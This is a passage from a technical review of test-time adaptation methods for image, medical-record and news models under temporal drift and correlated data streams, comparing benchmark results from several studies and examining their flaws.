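The EVIS and CIFAR-10-C tests use different networks and classes as well as different types of shift, so CIFAR-10-C is better compared with CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind CIFAR-10. Schirmer and colleagues tested CIFAR-10.1 with the same network, classes and batch size as CIFAR-10-C. Its photographs differ from the training images without any artificial damage, though they aren't a record of ageing.

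| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 88.25% | 86.90% | 56.48% |
| BN | 86.45% | 90.18% | 79.27% |
| TENT | 86.75% | 90.87% | 83.09% |
| CoTTA | 86.75% | 90.62% | 85.27% |
| T3A | 88.28% | 87.83% | 57.90% |

The source model is about equally accurate on the new photographs and the mildly corrupted ones, but BN lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on the new photographs and raises it by 3.3 points on the corrupted ones. Its effect therefore depends on the kind of change, not just on how much the change reduces the source model's accuracy.

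Yearbook fits the explanation less well, because feature-adapting methods do help there. But portraits from different decades also differ in lighting and photographic style, and new normalisation statistics may correct for some of that. Schirmer and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since adding BN to STAD raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Yearbook but lowered it by 1.9 on FMoW-Time and 12.4 on EVIS.

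Some of the lost accuracy may be impossible for any method to recover. *Tracking Adaptation Time* plots the features of Yearbook portraits decade by decade. The male and female clusters are well separated for 1955–1964 but overlap increasingly in later decades. If the two classes really have become harder to tell apart, adapting to the new portraits can't fully restore the old accuracy.

### CLIP models and BayesTTA

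The models in these tests were trained on a few thousand to about a hundred thousand images, whereas CLIP, a vision-language model, was trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP can classify an image without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by picking the closest match from a set of phrases such as "a photo of a hospital".

In *BayesTTA*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation of CLIP on all 16 years of FMoW-Time and all 84 years of Yearbook, in order and in batches of 128. They used two versions of CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into features. ResNet-50 has batch normalisation, and ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features independently of the rest of the batch.

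Their own method, also called BayesTTA, adapts both the classifier and the features:

1. CLIP gives each image a zero-shot score for every class.
2. BayesTTA uses the features of each batch to update a running mean μₖ, covariance Σₖ and frequency πₖ for each class k. It doesn't store any images. A statistical test on the first batch decides whether all classes should share one covariance.
3. It then scores how well an image's feature vector z fits each class:

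   Dₖ(z) = log πₖ − ½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) − ½ log |Σₖ|

The score Dₖ(z) is high when class k is common and z lies close to the class's mean, allowing for how widely the class spreads in each direction. The method adds α Dₖ(z) to CLIP's own score, where α is a fixed weight, and predicts the class with the highest total. Finally, it adjusts the encoder's normalisation layers to move CLIP's own predictions towards the combined ones.

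The running mean weights old and new images equally. Once a class has 10,000 images, another 100 move its mean only about 1% of the way towards their own average. This keeps the estimates stable but makes them slower and slower to follow drift.

The table gives accuracies over all the years. Cui and colleagues ran TENT in two ways, either resetting the model regularly or letting its updates accumulate ("continual"). RoTTA is Yuan and colleagues' method for correlated streams. TDA stores features from confident predictions without changing CLIP's weights. WATT adapts the model with several text prompts and averages the resulting weights.

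| Method | FMoW-Time, ResNet-50 | FMoW-Time, ViT-B/16 | Yearbook, ResNet-50 | Yearbook, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 12.32% | 20.17% | 90.64% | 95.76% |
| TENT, with resets | 12.50% | 20.56% | 90.67% | 95.67% |
| TENT, continual | 3.51% | 3.64% | 53.33% | 95.83% |
| CoTTA | 1.22% | 2.33% | 68.83% | 88.80% |
| RoTTA | 3.37% | 20.62% | 71.32% | 95.94% |
| TDA | 13.58% | 20.47% | 90.40% | 95.69% |
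| WATT | 12.27% | 21.89% | 90.81% | 96.08% |
| BayesTTA | 15.39% | 23.63% | 91.73% | 96.29% |

Continual TENT collapses on the satellite images with both encoders. From 2005 onwards, the two encoders' accuracies match to two decimal places in every year. Two different networks are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so both had probably begun to give every image the same label. Their accuracy would then equal that class's share of the year's images.

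TENT probably collapsed with ViT-B/16 because it reinforced its own mistakes. CLIP starts out wrong on about 80% of the satellite images, so making its predictions more confident mostly strengthens wrong answers. On Yearbook, the same encoder starts out about 96% correct, and continual TENT does no harm. Batch statistics can't have caused the collapse on satellite images, because ViT-B/16 doesn't use them. Regular resets prevented the collapse with both encoders but left TENT with almost no gain.

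CoTTA collapses here, although it lost less than half a point on FMoW-Time in Schirmer and colleagues' test. Their source model was far more accurate than CLIP on satellite images, and they tuned CoTTA's settings on FMoW-Time. Either difference could explain why CoTTA did not collapse in their test.

BayesTTA has the highest accuracy in every column, though it gains only 1.1 and 0.5 points on Yearbook. It gains 3.1 and 3.5 points on FMoW-Time, but these gains may have little to do with ageing. CLIP isn't first trained on earlier years in this test, and its unadapted accuracy mostly rises over time, from 14.77% in 2002 to 22.25% in 2017 with ViT-B/16. BayesTTA already gains two points in 2002, so it is probably correcting more for the difference between satellite images and CLIP's training images than for changes since 2002.

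Cui and colleagues also tested BayesTTA with one part removed at a time, using ResNet-50. Without the encoder updates in step 5, accuracy on FMoW-Time fell by only 0.06 points, to 15.33%. It fell from 75.07% to 38.58% on handwritten digits artificially rotated by up to 80 degrees, and from 81.59% to 65.45% on CIFAR-10 images with artificial changes in brightness. Adapting the features therefore helped greatly with the artificial changes but made almost no difference on the real satellite images, which agrees with Schirmer and colleagues' results.

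### Evidence from 2026

More recent work on CLIP supports the distinction between corruption and other kinds of shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the ViT-B/16 encoder. DeYO, a newer method that adjusts normalisation layers as TENT does, raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 25.51% to 34.98%. On four sets of natural variations, including sketches and artworks, it raised average accuracy only from 57.20% to 57.86%.

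TPS, which shifts the vectors that represent the class names, showed the opposite pattern, gaining 5.8 points on the natural variations and 1.9 on the corruptions. Huang and colleagues explain the contrast much as Schirmer and colleagues do. They argue that corruption disturbs low-level image statistics, which normalisation layers are well suited to correcting. None of their test sets tracks images over the years, so we don't know whether TPS would do as well on ageing images.

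Adaptation can also raise average accuracy slightly while rarely correcting a mistake. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared answers on individual images before and after TPT, a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompt separately for each image. On ImageNet and on EuroSAT, a satellite collection, under 10% of the adaptations corrected a mistake. The rest left a wrong answer wrong, left a correct answer correct or turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Neither test used images in date order.

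Holzinger and Colletti (2026) used dated portraits in *Drift Happens*, but without test-time adaptation. They trained models on Yearbook portraits up to a cutoff year, tested them on later ones, and repeated this for many cutoffs. Their larger convolutional networks averaged about 93% accuracy on held-out portraits from the cutoff period and 79% on later ones, a loss of about 14 points. They also trained simple classifiers on top of nine pretrained encoders, including CLIP's, without changing the encoders. These models lost 7.9 to 10.4 points, although they were less accurate to begin with.

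The choice of model can matter more than the choice of adaptation method. Unadapted CLIP with ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 95.76% on Yearbook, while the best result in Schirmer and colleagues' tests was 86.56%, from the more compute-intensive version of STAD combined with BN. The two averages cover different years, but the gap is about nine points, and no method raised either model's accuracy by much more than five points. On the satellite images, the same version of CLIP did far worse than a network trained on earlier satellite images, with an accuracy of 20.17% against 68.94%.

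## What happens on patient records and news?

Models trained on patient records and news headlines perform worse on later data, as image models do. On Wild-Time's tasks, ERM loses 18 points of AUC when predicting deaths in hospital and nine points of accuracy when classifying headlines. Part of the hospital loss probably comes from a new coding system rather than from changes in patients or treatment. Researchers have rarely tested TTA on time-ordered data of either kind, and results from the most similar tests are not very encouraging.

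### Predicting readmission and death

MIMIC-IV contains anonymised records from a Boston hospital. In *Wild-Time*, models predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 15 days (the readmission task) and whether a patient will die during the stay (the mortality task).

Each example is one hospital admission, and the input is a list of codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments. These codes cover the whole stay, so a doctor couldn't use the mortality task's predictions while the patient is still being treated.

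Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) shifted each patient's dates in *MIMIC-IV* by a random amount to protect privacy. The gaps between one patient's visits are still correct, but two patients with the same recorded year may have visited in different years. Researchers know the true date of a visit only to within a three-year block.

Wild-Time therefore trains on two blocks, 2008–2010 and 2011–2013, and tests on two more, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Two test periods are too few to show how performance declines from year to year. Patients within a block also can't be ordered by arrival, so the data can't provide a realistic stream for online TTA.

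The table gives average scores on the later periods for the hospital tasks and HuffPost, the news task. Standard deviations over three training runs are in brackets.

| Method | Readmission (accuracy) | Mortality (AUC) | HuffPost (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.33% (3.45) | 72.89% (8.96) | 70.42% (1.15) |
| Fine-tuning | 62.19% (3.71) | 63.37% (1.91) | 69.59% (0.10) |
| EWC | 66.40% (0.09) | 62.07% (1.52) | 69.42% (1.00) |
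| SI | 62.60% (3.27) | 61.76% (0.58) | 70.46% (0.27) |
| A-GEM | 63.95% (0.14) | 61.78% (0.27) | 70.22% (0.50) |
| CORAL-T | 57.31% (4.45) | 77.98% (2.57) | 70.05% (0.63) |
| IRM-T | 56.53% (3.36) | 76.17% (6.32) | 70.21% (1.05) |
| GroupDRO-T | 56.12% (4.35) | 76.88% (4.74) | 69.53% (0.54) |
| LISA | 56.90% (0.95) | 76.34% (8.94) | 69.99% (0.60) |
| mixup | 58.82% (4.03) | 73.69% (7.83) | 71.18% (1.17) |
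| SWA | 59.88% (5.48) | 69.53% (1.60) | 70.98% (0.05) |

CORAL-T appears to beat ERM by 5.1 points on mortality. But ERM's score varied so much between runs that the standard error of this gap is about 5.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The evidence for GroupDRO-T's 4.0-point lead is even weaker.

The readmission scores have a different problem. A rule that ignored the patient's record might have beaten all 11 methods on part of this test. When Yao and colleagues repeated the test with a third of the training data, mixup and LISA both scored 30.29% in their worse block, with no variation between runs. Most likely, both methods gave every patient in that block the same answer. If so, giving them all the opposite answer would have scored 69.71%. With the full training data, no method in the table averaged that much in either block, and EWC came closest, with 68.11% in its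 better block.

### The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). American hospitals switched from the ninth version (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) in October 2015, during Wild-Time's test years. The 2014–2016 block mixes the two versions, and the 2017–2019 block should contain only ICD-10.

ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes look quite different. In PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo 2.2*, a small sample of emergency records, the ICD-9 code for pneumonia is 486, and an ICD-10 code for a blocked artery in the lung is I2699. Some codes have different meanings in the two versions. For example, E878 marks a complication of surgery in ICD-9 and a disorder of the body's salts and fluids in ICD-10.

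Yao and colleagues built the model's vocabulary from ICD-9 codes and don't explain how they handled admissions coded in ICD-10. Their scores suggest that the switch to ICD-10 mattered. ERM's mortality AUC averaged about 80% in its better test block and 66% in its worse one. Since they report that performance fell over time, the worse block was presumably 2017–2019. The four continual-learning methods averaged 50% to 52% in their worse block, hardly better than ranking patients at random.

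The later deaths were not inherently harder to predict. When Yao and colleagues added records from the later years to the training data, ERM's mortality AUC on the test years rose to 91.00%, about the same as its original in-distribution score. The codes still contained the information needed to predict deaths, but a model trained only on earlier records couldn't use it. For readmission, however, training on all the years lowered accuracy from 61.33% to 57.18%. We therefore can't confidently attribute the original drop in readmission accuracy on the test years to the passage of time.

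Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*. They trained separate mortality models on each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on every year. The models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the coding switch.

This happened even though the team had merged the codes of both versions into broad groups, such as diseases of the circulatory system. Some common groups became much rarer after the switch, probably because the same conditions and procedures fall into other groups under the new version. The death rate stayed stable, which rules out label shift as the cause.

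Fernández-Narro and colleagues had to estimate each admission's year and could be off by a year either way, which may have made the break look sharper than it was. They reached the same main conclusions using the original three-year blocks.

Part of the "drift" in the MIMIC tasks is therefore a change in record-keeping. It is unclear how large that part is, because treatments and patients changed over the same years. The switch also fits poorly with Wild-Time's requirement that change be gradual.

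TTA is badly suited to this kind of change. TENT can rescale a model's features, but that doesn't supply the meaning of an unfamiliar code. Translating the codes is the more obvious fix, though the results from merged groups show that a coarse translation isn't enough. Researchers could now avoid the problem by training on 2017–2019 and testing on the 2020–2022 block that Johnson and colleagues added in July 2024. Both periods use the same coding system, although the test years include the pandemic.

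### Intensive-care studies

A model that relies less on codes seems to lose less performance over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the same database but included laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, the models predicted death within a week, a long stay, sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and the need for a ventilator.

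They trained on 2008–2010 and tested on each later block. The largest drop on any task was 9.0 points of AUC, for sepsis, so mortality prediction lost less. In Wild-Time, ERM's mortality AUC fell by 25 points between the training years and the worse test block. The two mortality tasks differ in other ways, but we would expect this contrast if the codes caused much of the drop in Wild-Time.

Guo and colleagues also estimated how the drop in sepsis prediction performance would affect 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. They assumed that doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%.

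| Training data | Patients | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The fourth row shows unsupervised domain adaptation, which here made the model's features statistically similar for old and new patients. It performed almost exactly as well as ordinary training on the same labelled years. Across all four tasks, neither this approach nor domain generalisation was reliably more robust than ERM, although Guo and colleagues trained 20 networks for each comparison. Their tuning tended to select settings so weak that the methods barely affected training.

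This is discouraging for TTA, which can use the same unlabelled records but not the labelled ones. Recent labels helped more. Extending the training data from 2010 to 2016 raised AUC by up to 4.9 points.

Pretraining may help too. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, a 2023 study, found that models pretrained on large collections of unlabelled health records lost less performance over time. As an example of the danger, the study describes a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic, whose developers used data from 2013 to 2015. On patients at a Michigan hospital in 2018 and 2019, the model performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms.

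Two recent studies adapt a model to each patient instead of following a trend across patients. In *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025), a model trained on admissions from 2016 to 2023 takes five update steps on each new patient and then returns to its original weights. The test patients include later admissions to the same hospital, admissions to a second hospital and a sample from MIMIC-IV. Because the model resets after each patient, the order of the patients can't affect its predictions, and it can't carry anything it learns about a changing population from one patient to the next.

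*ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's weights fixed. Every hour, the model reprocesses the patient's growing record and makes a new forecast of whether vital signs such as heart rate will cross a set level. In all 12 comparisons, the AUC of these updated forecasts was 7.3 to 15.3 points higher than that of forecasts the same model had made for the same period after only six hours of data.

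To check that the new measurements had improved the forecasts, Li and colleagues replaced them with another patient's, and the forecasts became much worse. When they ran the unchanged model on MIMIC-IV, the updated forecasts were still better in eight of nine comparisons. However, they were better than simply repeating the patient's last measured value in only one of the nine. The method follows a patient over hours, so these results don't show whether it would work as medicine changes over years.

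### Sorting news headlines

In the HuffPost task, which has no comparable break in record-keeping, a model sorts headlines into 11 categories, such as Crime, Sports and Travel. Yao and colleagues train on headlines from 2012–2015 and test on headlines from 2016–2018, with 63,907 in all. One training headline, filed under Tech, is about an app from Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. A later one is about a crash that may have involved Tesla's Autopilot.

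The original collection had 41 categories, but Yao and colleagues kept only those that appeared in every year. Real news sites add and drop categories, so the task leaves out a change that a deployed model would face.

All 11 methods score between 69.42% and 71.18% on the later headlines, and the best, mixup, recovers less than a tenth of ERM's nine-point loss. Training ERM on labelled headlines from every year raises its score to 78.11%, which recovers most of the loss. The later headlines are therefore not much harder to classify if the model has seen labelled examples from their time.

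Yao and colleagues also tried training on a third of the usual data, and accuracy fell below 17% for every method, even on headlines from the training years. Random guessing would give 9%. A pretrained language model should do far better with more than 10,000 examples, so those runs probably failed for some technical reason and shouldn't guide the choice of method.

### Why image methods carry over poorly

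Many TTA methods for images work through batch normalisation, which models for medical codes and text usually lack. Wild-Time uses Transformers for both, which normally have layer normalisation instead, so there are no batch statistics to replace. TENT can still tune the scale and offset of the normalisation layers, but it can't replace batch statistics, the step that accounted for nearly all of its effect on Yearbook and EVIS.

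In tests on images, *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) found layer normalisation less sensitive than batch normalisation to an uneven mix of classes. But *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation can still cause a model without batch normalisation to give every image the same label.

Medical data make that failure more likely because the classes are so unequal in size. About 2.9% of the admissions studied by Fernández-Narro and colleagues ended in death. At that rate, a random batch of 64 admissions contains about two deaths on average, and roughly one batch in seven contains none. *DELTA* (2023) showed in experiments on images that entropy minimisation favours classes that already dominate the predictions.

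Minimising entropy can also hide a risk that the doctor needs to know about. If a model correctly estimates a patient's risk of death at 20%, minimising entropy pushes that figure towards zero, because a prediction of certain survival has less entropy.

*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested several TTA methods on tables of data, including two medical tasks in which the shifts were between groups of patients rather than between years. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on each class, so giving every patient the same answer scores 50%.

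| Method | Hospital readmission | Death in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| TENT | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| EATA | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| SAR | 57.1% | 51.1% |
| LAME | 54.9% | 50.0% |

None of these methods improved on the source model. LAME did worst, although it had barely changed accuracy on the aged images. It assumes that similar examples share a label, and Kim and colleagues found that this assumption often fails for tabular data. Two patients can have the same recorded measurements but different risks because of something that isn't in the table.

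Their own method, AdapTable, corrects for label shift instead. It first adjusts how confident the predictions are, then estimates how common each class is in the current data and multiplies each class's probability by

p_new(y) / p_train(y)

before rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose 5% of the training patients died but the current rate is 10%. A predicted risk of 20% would rise to about 35%. AdapTable averages the figures before and after this correction, which gives about 27%.

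The method also improved CatBoost, a model based on decision trees, raising its balanced accuracy from 63.4% to 65.4% on readmission and from 81.4% to 82.6% on deaths. As with the portraits, the choice of model mattered more than adaptation. On deaths, CatBoost without adaptation scored 25 points higher than the neural network. The correction would help little on MIMIC-IV mortality over time, because the death rate there hardly changed.

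### Language models that have already read the test years

Pretrained language models complicate any test on dated text. Even if a benchmark trains a classifier only on headlines up to 2015, the underlying language model may have learned from later text. If that text covers the people and events in the test headlines, the test no longer measures how well a model handles an unknown future.

Wild-Time's own news model is open to this objection. It starts from DistilBERT, a small language model released in 2019, whose training text included Wikipedia. That text could easily have included articles about the events of 2016 and 2017. Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Lazaridou and colleagues that language models do worse on text written after their training period, and worse still as the gap grows. A model trained on later text should therefore have an advantage. The size of that advantage on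 HuffPost is unknown, but it was too small to prevent a nine-point drop in accuracy.

The problem is greater for current language models, whose training text extends years beyond 2018. Because the collection is public, that text may include the test headlines themselves, perhaps with their categories, as well as other writing about the same events. A high score could therefore reflect memorization. The same concern applies to CLIP's accuracy of about 96% on Yearbook, because OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 and the last portraits date from 2013.

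MIMIC-IV is less likely to be in a language model's training data, because researchers must register and sign an agreement before downloading it. A model could still have learned from the public ICD manuals how the old and new codes correspond, but a hospital could legitimately use that knowledge.

To test adaptation to future news fairly, researchers need either a language model whose training text ends before the test years or headlines newer than the model. Comparing two similar models, one trained on text up to 2015 and the other on text up to 2018, would show how much the later text contributes.

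## How are correlated streams made from corrupted images, and what do they do to the scores?

Dated collections rarely record the order in which examples arrived. Yearbook, for example, gives the year of each portrait but not its order within that year. Researchers who study correlation between nearby examples therefore usually create it by rearranging corrupted images so that those of the same class arrive close together. The images and the class totals stay the same, but the scores of many adaptation methods change greatly. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's error rate rises from 17.8% to 75.5%.

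### Spreading each class over time slots

In 2022 Gong and colleagues published a recipe that several later tests reuse. It treats the stream as a row of K time slots:

1. For each class, draw K random proportions that add up to 1.
2. Divide the images of that class among the slots in those proportions.
3. Join the slots end to end.

The proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into parts. Its concentration parameter, δ, controls how uneven the parts are. A small δ puts most of the class into one or two slots, while a large δ gives every slot a similar share, so the stream resembles a shuffled one.

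Suppose there are three classes of 1,000 images each and four slots. With a small δ, the draws might look like these invented ones:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 850 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Dogs | 20 | 30 | 950 | 0 |
| Ships | 0 | 700 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 870 | 830 | 1,000 | 300 |

The images in this stream are almost all cats at first, then mostly ships, then dogs, then ships again. The slots differ in length because each class's images are split independently of the other classes.

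ImageNet-C has only 50 images per class for each corruption, too few to divide this way, so Gong and colleagues sorted it by class. A batch of 64 then contains images from two or three of the 1,000 classes.

### Why δ alone does not fix the correlation

Papers usually describe a correlated stream by its δ, which is often 0.1. But the number of slots matters too. If a class puts a share qₖ of its images into slot k, two of its images picked at random both land there with probability qₖ². Adding this up over the slots and averaging over the random draws gives the chance that the two images share a slot:

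s = (δ + 1) / (Kδ + 1)

For δ = 0.1 and K = 10, s is 1.1 / 2, or 0.55. An even spread would give 0.10.

Batch statistics depend on the mix of classes in a batch, so it also helps to know how often two images in the same slot share a class. Two images of different classes share a slot with probability 1/K. With C classes of equal size, the proportion of same-slot pairs that also share a class is therefore roughly

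s / (s + (C − 1)/K)

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 images in ten classes, with δ fixed at 0.1.

| Slots | Average slot length | Chance that two images of a class share a slot | Same-slot pairs that share a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 images | 0.92 | 17% |
| 10 | 1,000 images | 0.55 | 38% |
| 100 | 100 images | 0.10 | 53% |

In a shuffled stream, 10% of pairs would share a class. Increasing the number of slots from two to 100 spreads each class more widely, but it also makes two classes less likely to land in the same slot. The slots become shorter and less mixed, even though δ hasn't changed.

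The order of images within each slot also matters, but *Supplementary Materials for Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan et al., 2023) lists the steps without specifying it. A slot of 1,000 images may hold several hundred from one class. If the images are grouped by class, many batches of 64 will contain a single class, whereas shuffling the slot draws every batch from its full mix.

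The appendix to *NOTE* doesn't give the number of slots either. Using the code that Gong and colleagues released is a better way to reproduce the paper's streams than rebuilding them from δ.

### Scores on the two kinds of stream

Gong and colleagues ran the same methods on shuffled and correlated versions of two image sets. The figures below are error rates. PL, or pseudo-labelling, trains the model on its own predictions as if they were correct. ONDA updates the stored normalisation statistics gradually instead of replacing them with each batch's statistics.

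| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| BN | 21.6% | 73.4% | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| ONDA | 21.7% | 63.6% | 46.5% | 49.6% |
| PL | 21.6% | 75.4% | 43.1% | 66.4% |
| TENT | 18.8% | 76.4% | 40.3% | 66.9% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% | 44.3% | 64.2% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
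| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 46.4% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10-C, correlation almost reverses the ranking of the older methods. CoTTA is the best of them on shuffled images and the second worst on correlated ones. LAME is the only one that does worse than the source model on shuffled images, and the only one that does better than it on correlated images. LAME does 39 points better than CoTTA on correlated images, so someone who chose between them using the shuffled scores would pick the wrong method for a correlated stream.

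BN accounts for most of the increase in error. Its error rate rises by 52 points even though it doesn't train anything, and TENT and CoTTA end up within about three points of BN.

The damage on CIFAR-100-C is milder. BN loses almost all of its benefit but still scores slightly better than the source model. Each class has only 100 test images, so a batch of 64 probably contains more classes than one from CIFAR-10-C. The source model is also wrong about two-thirds of the time, so adaptation has less accuracy to lose.

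Gong and colleagues also varied δ and found that the older methods' errors grew as δ fell. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found the same for BN, PL, TENT and CoTTA on CIFAR-100-C, whereas LAME improved slightly as correlation increased. One sentence in their paper mistakenly links these losses to a *larger* δ, but they correctly state elsewhere that a smaller δ means more correlation.

Larger batches reduced the errors of every method Yuan and colleagues tested except LAME. A larger batch covers more of the stream, so it contains more classes. LAME got slightly worse, probably because its assumption that similar images share a label is harder to apply when a batch contains many classes. But users can't always choose a large batch, because waiting for more images delays the first prediction.

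### Data in their natural order

These streams are mainly useful if real data sometimes looks like them, so Gong and colleagues also tested three datasets in the order they were recorded.

KITTI contains consecutive images from a car's camera. The model was trained on the original images and tested on versions with artificial rain. Its error rate was 12.3% without adaptation and 39.6% with TENT.

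HARTH and ExtraSensory contain motion-sensor recordings of people's everyday activities. People walk, sit or lie down for minutes at a time, so neighbouring readings usually share a label. For HARTH, the model was trained on data from sensors on some people's backs and tested on data from sensors on other people's thighs. For ExtraSensory, it was trained on data from some people's phones and tested on data from other people's phones. TENT had a higher error rate than the source model on both datasets, though the gap was much smaller than on KITTI.

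These results show that TENT can do harm on naturally ordered data, and that the problem isn't limited to images. They are weaker evidence that the order causes the harm. Road scenes contain far more cars than anything else, so shuffled KITTI batches would also be unbalanced. Running the same images in random order would show how much of the harm comes from their order.

### Changing the corruption as well

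Gong and colleagues' correlated streams use one corruption at a time. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced a "practical" stream in which the corruption also changes. The model goes through all 15 corruptions at the highest severity without a reset. For each corruption, the researchers draw new Dirichlet proportions and build a new correlated stretch.

The table gives error rates averaged over the 15 corruptions, with δ = 0.1 and a batch size of 64. RoTTA is Yuan and colleagues' own method.

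| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| BN | 75.2% | 52.9% |
| PL | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| TENT | 86.0% | 92.8% |
| CoTTA | 83.2% | 52.2% |
| LAME | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| NOTE | 31.1% | 73.8% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |

BN's error rate on CIFAR-100-C is 12 points lower in Yuan and colleagues' test than in Gong and colleagues' test, yet it counts as a failure in Yuan's because the source model was much better, with an error rate of 46.4% instead of 66.6%. Whether adaptation helps on a correlated stream therefore depends partly on how good the unadapted model was.

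The longer stream also separates methods that looked alike on a single corruption. On CIFAR-100-C, BN's error rate stays between 45% and 59% throughout, because it keeps nothing from earlier batches. TENT begins at 53.3% and passes 90% by the third corruption, as its mistakes build up. NOTE, which performed well with correlation alone, starts at 45.7% and exceeds 90% from the tenth corruption onwards.

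Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with the corruptions in ten different orders. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error rate ranged from 84.4% to 86.7%, and BN's barely changed. RoTTA's ranged from 25.2% to 27.7%, and the lowest rate happened to come from the order used for the headline result.

Two averages in the main paper's summary of these runs look wrong. The summary lists error rates of 82.3% for TENT and 75.2% for PL, but the ten results for each method in the supplement average 85.3% and 83.4%. The PL row repeats BN's scores on both image sets, which suggests a copying error.

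Yuan and colleagues also applied the recipe to uncorrupted images from DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in six styles, including paintings and sketches. They trained a model on one style and tested it on the other five in turn, with images of the same class grouped together. The average error rate was 72.7% for the source model, 77.3% for BN and 85.8% for TENT.

### Streams from a Markov chain

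Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *UniTTA*, replaced time slots with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the state is the class of the current image. The next image has the same class with probability α, and each of the other n − 1 classes has probability

(1 − α) / (n − 1)

With ten classes, an α of 0.1 gives a shuffled stream, since every class is equally likely each time. The average run of one class lasts 1 / (1 − α) images, so an α of 0.95 gives an average run of 20 images. At an α of 1, the class never changes unless the researcher intervenes.

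A second chain controls the corruption in the same way. Classes and corruptions can each be shuffled, correlated or continuous, and each can be balanced or unbalanced. That makes six settings for each, or 36 possible streams. Du and colleagues tested 24, leaving out those in which a single class continues without a break because they considered this rare in practice.

Separate chains make it possible to change one factor at a time. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C, with balanced classes and corruptions. "In turn" means each corruption finishes before the next begins, and "mixed" means the corruptions come in random order.

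| Method | Classes shuffled, corruptions in turn | Classes shuffled, corruptions mixed | Classes correlated, corruptions in turn | Classes correlated, corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| BN | 21.0% | 34.2% | 49.4% | 57.0% |
| TENT | 24.0% | 59.4% | 70.3% | 83.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.7% | 33.8% | 53.2% | 63.9% |
| LAME | 45.1% | 44.6% | 41.4% | 40.5% |

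For BN, mixing the corruptions adds 13 points to the error rate even when the classes are well shuffled, because a single mean and variance can't suit several corruptions in one batch. Correlating the classes does more harm, adding 28 points, and doing both adds 36.

Du and colleagues list the third column as equivalent to Yuan and colleagues' practical stream, and both streams have correlated classes and present the corruptions in turn. But BN's error rate is 49.4% in the third column and 75.2% in the practical stream, although the source models' error rates are almost identical. CoTTA's scores differ by 30 points. The most likely explanation is that the Markov stream is much less correlated. If runs of one class last about 20 images, a batch of 64 will usually contain several classes.

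The chain also ties class imbalance to correlation, though the benchmark treats them as independent. To make some classes ten times as common as others, it gives the rarer classes a lower α. If the most common of ten classes has an α of 0.95, the rarest has 0.5, and its runs average two images instead of 20. The average run over all ten classes falls from 20 images to about eight. The unbalanced stream is therefore less correlated, which probably explains why BN does better on it, with an error rate of 41.5% instead of 49.4%.

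On ImageNet-C, correlation pushes the error rates of BN, TENT and CoTTA above 93%. The table gives error rates with the corruptions in turn and the classes balanced:

| Method | Classes shuffled | Classes correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| BN | 69.3% | 93.8% |
| TENT | 70.6% | 98.7% |
| CoTTA | 66.9% | 95.1% |
| LAME | 82.6% | 74.5% |

LAME scores seven points higher than the source model on the correlated stream and slightly lower on the shuffled one. Correlation can therefore provide useful information as well as cause errors. If the last few images all showed buses, the next one probably does too, and LAME can use this because it compares the images in a batch.

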